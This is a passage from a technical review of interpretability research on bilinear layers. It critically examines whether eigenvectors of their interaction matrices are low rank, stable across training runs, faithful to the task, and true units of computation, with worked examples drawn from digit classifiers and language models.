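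*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) extends the method to stacks of bilinear layers without attention by using each eigenvector of one layer as an output direction for the layer below. With six layers and 512 dimensions, this produces 512⁶, or about 18 million billion, first-layer eigenvectors for each output. The description is exact, but it is too long to be useful in practice unless most of these eigenvectors are negligible.

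### Trained interaction matrices have low rank

In the image classifiers, most eigenvectors are negligible. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that keeping only 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit reduces accuracy by less than one percentage point.

For one output and fixed output weights, weight decay acts as a nuclear-norm penalty, so the theory predicts low rank. In the simplest case, this penalty removes small eigenvalues and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Similarly, in Pearce and colleagues' classifiers, weight decay removed many small eigenvalues but had little effect on the eigenvectors.

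However, these classifiers have ten outputs and trainable output weights. The weight decay penalty for one hidden unit is ‖p‖² + ‖l‖² + ‖r‖², where p is its vector of output weights and l and r are its two vectors of input weights. If s is the product of the lengths of these three vectors, the smallest possible penalty is 3s^(2/3). The minimum is 3 for one unit with s = 1, but 3.78 in total for two units with s = ½ each. Weight decay therefore favours using few hidden units in the whole layer. This limits the rank of every interaction matrix to twice the number of units in use, but it is no reason to expect one digit's matrix to have a much lower rank than that.

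The effect of noise is less clear. Pearce and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images, which produced eigenvectors that look more like digits. Their main text states that more noise lowers the rank, but their appendix states that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors. The theory fits the appendix better. For a quadratic network and the squared error, noise of variance σ² adds

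4σ²‖Sx‖² + 2σ⁴‖S‖²

to the expected loss on an input x, and also shifts the average output. These terms penalize the squares of the eigenvalues. As noted in the section on weight decay, a penalty of this kind shrinks eigenvalues without setting any to zero.

In language models, the evidence for low rank depends partly on the choice of output directions. Pearce and colleagues studied three bilinear transformers with 33 million to 335 million parameters, and took the output directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each output feature, they compared its true activation with an approximation that uses only the leading eigenvectors, on inputs where the feature was active. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and with two it exceeded 0.75 for most features.

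If the inputs were Gaussian and included those where the feature is inactive, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that one eigenvalue accounts for 42% of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. On real text, the correlation also depends on the input distribution, so it does not directly measure the matrix's rank.

Training the autoencoder for longer also has a large effect. In a test on one layer of the largest model, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The transformer's weights were the same throughout. Perhaps longer training finds the directions that the layer uses, but even then the low rank depends on both the layer and the dictionary.

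For a stack of layers, the rank also depends on the method of decomposition, and decomposing each layer separately may make the network look much more complicated than it is. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, trained a network with three bilinear layers on the house-number photographs. They could remove about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy. The effective number of dimensions at the four points between layers ranged from 83 to 229 when they decomposed each layer separately, but from 2 to 13 when they took the whole network into account.

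Some tasks do not have low rank. In modular addition, the eigenvalues of the simplest matrix for one answer all have the same size, so keeping only a few eigenvectors would discard most of the function.

### Different runs find the same eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues trained five digit classifiers of each size from different starting weights. The leading eigenvectors of same-sized networks had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was higher for larger networks. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the leading eigenvectors of a network with only 30 dimensions still had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 with their best matches in networks with 300 dimensions.

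The theory explains such agreement for networks with one output. With enough hidden units, fixed output weights and weight decay, the problem is convex in S. If the problem has a single minimum, every run that reaches it has the same S, and therefore the same eigenvectors unless some eigenvalues are equal.

Two runs can also find different eigenvectors when the eigenvalues are close but not equal. Suppose that the runs find the same two-by-two matrix, except that the off-diagonal entries are 0 in one and 0.05 in the other. If the diagonal entries are 3 and 1, the eigenvectors differ by 1.4 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 1.1 and 1, they differ by 22.5 degrees. Two networks with nearly identical outputs can therefore have quite different eigenvectors, so a measure such as tensor similarity is a better test of whether the networks agree.

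When several outputs share hidden units, the problem is no longer convex, and training runs may learn different functions. Classification adds another ambiguity because the usual loss depends only on the differences between outputs. In digit classification, adding the same matrix to all ten digits' interaction matrices changes no prediction but can change every eigenvector. Under gradient flow, weight decay resolves this ambiguity by driving the sum of the ten matrices to zero. The matrix for the digit 3 then describes how the evidence for a 3 differs from the average over all digits.

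The training data alone do not determine the matrices either. An interaction matrix for 784-pixel images has 307,720 free entries, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. The observed agreement must therefore come partly from regularization, the training process or the simplicity of the data.

One experiment suggests that the eigenvectors depend heavily on the data. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) trained a gated layer that applies a nonlinear function to one of its two factors, then computed eigenvectors as if the layer were bilinear. The most important eigenvectors had a similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer, and none fell below 0.5. Agreement between two different kinds of layer can't come from the bilinear form alone. But both studies used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so it is unclear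 whether the agreement extends to harder tasks.

### The leading eigenvectors reflect the task

The best evidence for this claim comes from a task with a known answer. In a 2023 interpretability challenge, a network had to label an image "true" if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on this task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target picture. The other eigenvalues were close to zero, and the few eigenvectors that seemed to reflect overfitting disappeared with stronger regularization.

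The theory predicts success in a case like this. The target is roughly a quadratic function with one important direction, and there are plenty of examples. For Gaussian inputs and one output, weight decay leads to the eigenvectors of T + δZ, the teacher's matrix plus noise, as described earlier. If a teacher eigenvalue s is large enough to stand out (s > δ), the cosine similarity between the learned eigenvector and the true one is

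√(1 − δ²/s²).

This is 0.42 for s = 1.1δ, 0.87 for s = 2δ and 0.97 for s = 4δ. An eigenvector that clearly stands out from the noise can therefore still be a distorted version of the true one.

Agreement between runs doesn't rule out this distortion, because the noise comes from the particular training examples and all runs on the same training set share it. Training networks on separate halves of the data would be a better test.

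In the extreme case of random labels, a wide bilinear layer with one output can fit up to about d²/2 of them exactly. The teacher's matrix is then zero and the eigenvectors describe only noise, yet with weight decay every run would find the same ones. The noise is visible in the eigenvalues, which fill a continuous range with none standing apart. Pearce and colleagues plot the eigenvalues for one feature of a language model against those of a random symmetric matrix, and the feature's largest positive and negative eigenvalues clearly stand out.

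This check is less reliable for real images, where overfitting can also produce large eigenvalues. Without regularization, the leading eigenvectors of the digit classifiers have large values near the edge of the image, where pixels are rarely on. If a pixel is zero in every training image, its weights get no gradient from the data and keep their random starting values unless weight decay removes them. If a pixel is on in only a few images, the network can use it to fit those images. Adding noise to the inputs largely removes both effects, because every pixel then varies.

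Test accuracy is a poor guide to whether this has happened. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, noise and weight decay together made the eigenvectors much cleaner but left accuracy unchanged, and the paper mentions that many different weights perform equally well. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer on modular addition, and it kept reorganizing after reaching perfect accuracy on new pairs. Its frequencies settled only near the end of training.

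*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* also tests this claim on modular addition, by measuring how evenly the learned matrices spread over the available frequencies. For addition modulo 97, the ideal matrices have an entropy of about 4.6, which corresponds to 97 equally strong components. The bilinear network reached about 3.5, or 33 components, while a ReLU network stayed below 2, or fewer than about 7 components. The bilinear network came closer to the ideal than the ReLU network but fell well short of recovering the full operation, although the paper describes its result as close to the ideal.

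Eigenvectors that reflect mistakes can still be useful because they can reveal real weaknesses in a network. Although the eigenvectors did not describe digits, Pearce and colleagues used the overfitted edge pixels in them to construct by hand a pattern that made the network misclassify images.

### The eigenvectors are the layer's own units of computation

This claim does not follow from the others. The method always returns perpendicular eigenvectors, so they can't match features that aren't perpendicular, as in the earlier example with two outputs. The same problem occurs with one output.

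Suppose a layer computes

(f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)², with f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

The two features have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6. Their matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and its eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), the directions of f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. If the eigenvectors were displayed as images, the first would resemble both features and the second would resemble neither.

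Defenders of the method can point to two checks, but this example passes both of them:

- **Truncation.** If the eigenvectors were meaningless, keeping only a few should ruin the network's accuracy. In the example, the first eigenvector alone accounts for 94% of the squared size of the matrix. The best approximation that uses only f₁ accounts for 68%. Truncation therefore favours the blend over the real feature, because the leading eigenvectors are by construction the best low-rank summary.
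- **Adversarial examples.** Pearce and colleagues constructed patterns from the eigenvectors for the digit 3 and added them to test images. Accuracy fell much more than with randomly rearranged versions of the same patterns, and the network often answered 3. This shows that the eigenvectors matter causally. But for a matrix with positive eigenvalues, the first eigenvector is simply the direction in which an input of fixed length produces the largest output. In the example, an attack along the blend would work better than one along either feature.

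An eigenvector can also be very similar to a feature and still be a blend of two features. The blended eigenvector has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each of the two features, about as high as the similarity between runs in the digit classifiers.

The mismatch also occurs in a layer with a single bilinear unit, (l·x)(r·x). If l and r have the same length, the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues point along l + r and l − r, so neither points along l or r.

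Pearce and colleagues' main example from a language model has this form. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66. Suppose for simplicity that the two eigenvectors are exactly the sum and the difference of a negation direction and a negative-sentiment direction, scaled to length one. If N and B are the input's components along these directions, the two terms add up to

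1.28·N·B − 0.02·(N² + B²).

The feature then activates only when both a negation and a negative word are present, like an AND gate. Neither eigenvector represents "negation" or "negative sentiment" by itself. Pearce and colleagues could interpret the plane that the eigenvectors span because they already had the input features from a sparse autoencoder.

In a digit classifier from *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most strongly activate the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. The network can still tell the digits apart, probably because the leading negative eigenvector responds to the horizontal bar of a 4 and cancels the effect. Reading only the leading positive eigenvector would give the wrong idea of which features raise the network's score for a 1.

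The layer's hidden units can sometimes be a better guide. *Structural Disentanglement* studies a target with two terms that share an input. In its simplest form, the target would be

x₁x₂ + x₂x₃.

The eigenvectors of x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ with nonzero eigenvalues are (1, √2, 1) and (1, −√2, 1). Each involves all three inputs, so removing one damages both terms equally. A layer could compute the terms in separate units or combine them in one unit as x₂(x₁ + x₃), and the outputs would be the same either way. In the experiment, which used blocks of inputs instead of single numbers, trained bilinear networks kept the terms in separate units. Removing the units most important for one term eliminated almost all of that term but preserved over 90% of the accuracy on the other. In a ReLU network, both terms deteriorated together.

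This is encouraging for editing bilinear networks, but it does not support using eigenvectors. The paper also cautions that its tasks have a clear algebraic structure and that the results may not carry over to unstructured tasks.

Using sparse features as inputs is a stronger reply than truncation or adversarial examples, because these features don't have to be perpendicular. One can rewrite the interaction matrix in terms of them and look for large entries. In the negation example, the dictionary's 2,048 input features form about 2.1 million pairs, and the 15 strongest interactions already show the AND-gate pattern. But Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

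The features also come from a dataset, so the explanation no longer rests on the weights alone. The features may not be unique either. Dooms and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features".

Another option is to look for the hidden units themselves with a CP decomposition, which can be unique when the layer has several outputs. Pearce and colleagues similarly suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the layer's tensor, so that the features need not be perpendicular. They expect requiring perpendicular features to be most problematic when an interaction matrix has high rank. Sharkey had already noted in 2023 that any choice of basic directions would be "somewhat arbitrary", and suggested using the data to choose directions that are as statistically independent as possible.

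### Quadratic approximations of ordinary networks

Most networks in use are not bilinear, but researchers can approximate them with quadratic functions and examine the eigenvectors of the approximation. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive formulas for the best quadratic approximation of standard and gated layers when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians.

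Their experiments use only a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. Even for this network, the exact calculation was too large because it needs a table of about 95 billion numbers. They therefore started from the solution for standard normal inputs and refined it by gradient descent on artificial images drawn from a Gaussian mixture. The final quadratic approximation explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

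This figure may come partly from the shape of the ReLU rather than from anything the network has learned. For a single ReLU unit with no bias and a standard normal input, the best quadratic function explains 97% of the variance, and the best linear function explains 73%. A quadratic approximation may explain more or less of the variance for a whole network, because the parts it captures can cancel or reinforce each other across units.

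Belrose and Rigg also tested whether their linear approximation captures what the ReLU network relies on by removing the approximation's four most important directions from the test images. The network's accuracy fell below 50%. Removing all ten reduced it to about chance, although people could still read the digits. This supports the linear approximation but does not test the eigenvectors of the quadratic one. Those eigenvectors changed during training. For the digit 3, they were easiest to interpret after about 4,000 to 16,000 steps and later developed artifacts as the network overfitted.

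An approximation lacks the exactness that made bilinear layers attractive. The error may be small on typical inputs and large on unusual ones, such as those that trigger a backdoor. Belrose and Rigg suggest applying the method to transformers, but acknowledge that it reveals little if the best quadratic approximation is poor, since higher-degree approximations require too much computation for large layers.

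Pearce and colleagues instead converted an existing language model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its gated layers while continuing to train it. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the conversion, and the gap was still shrinking. The interaction matrices describe the converted layers exactly, but the original model may compute its outputs differently.
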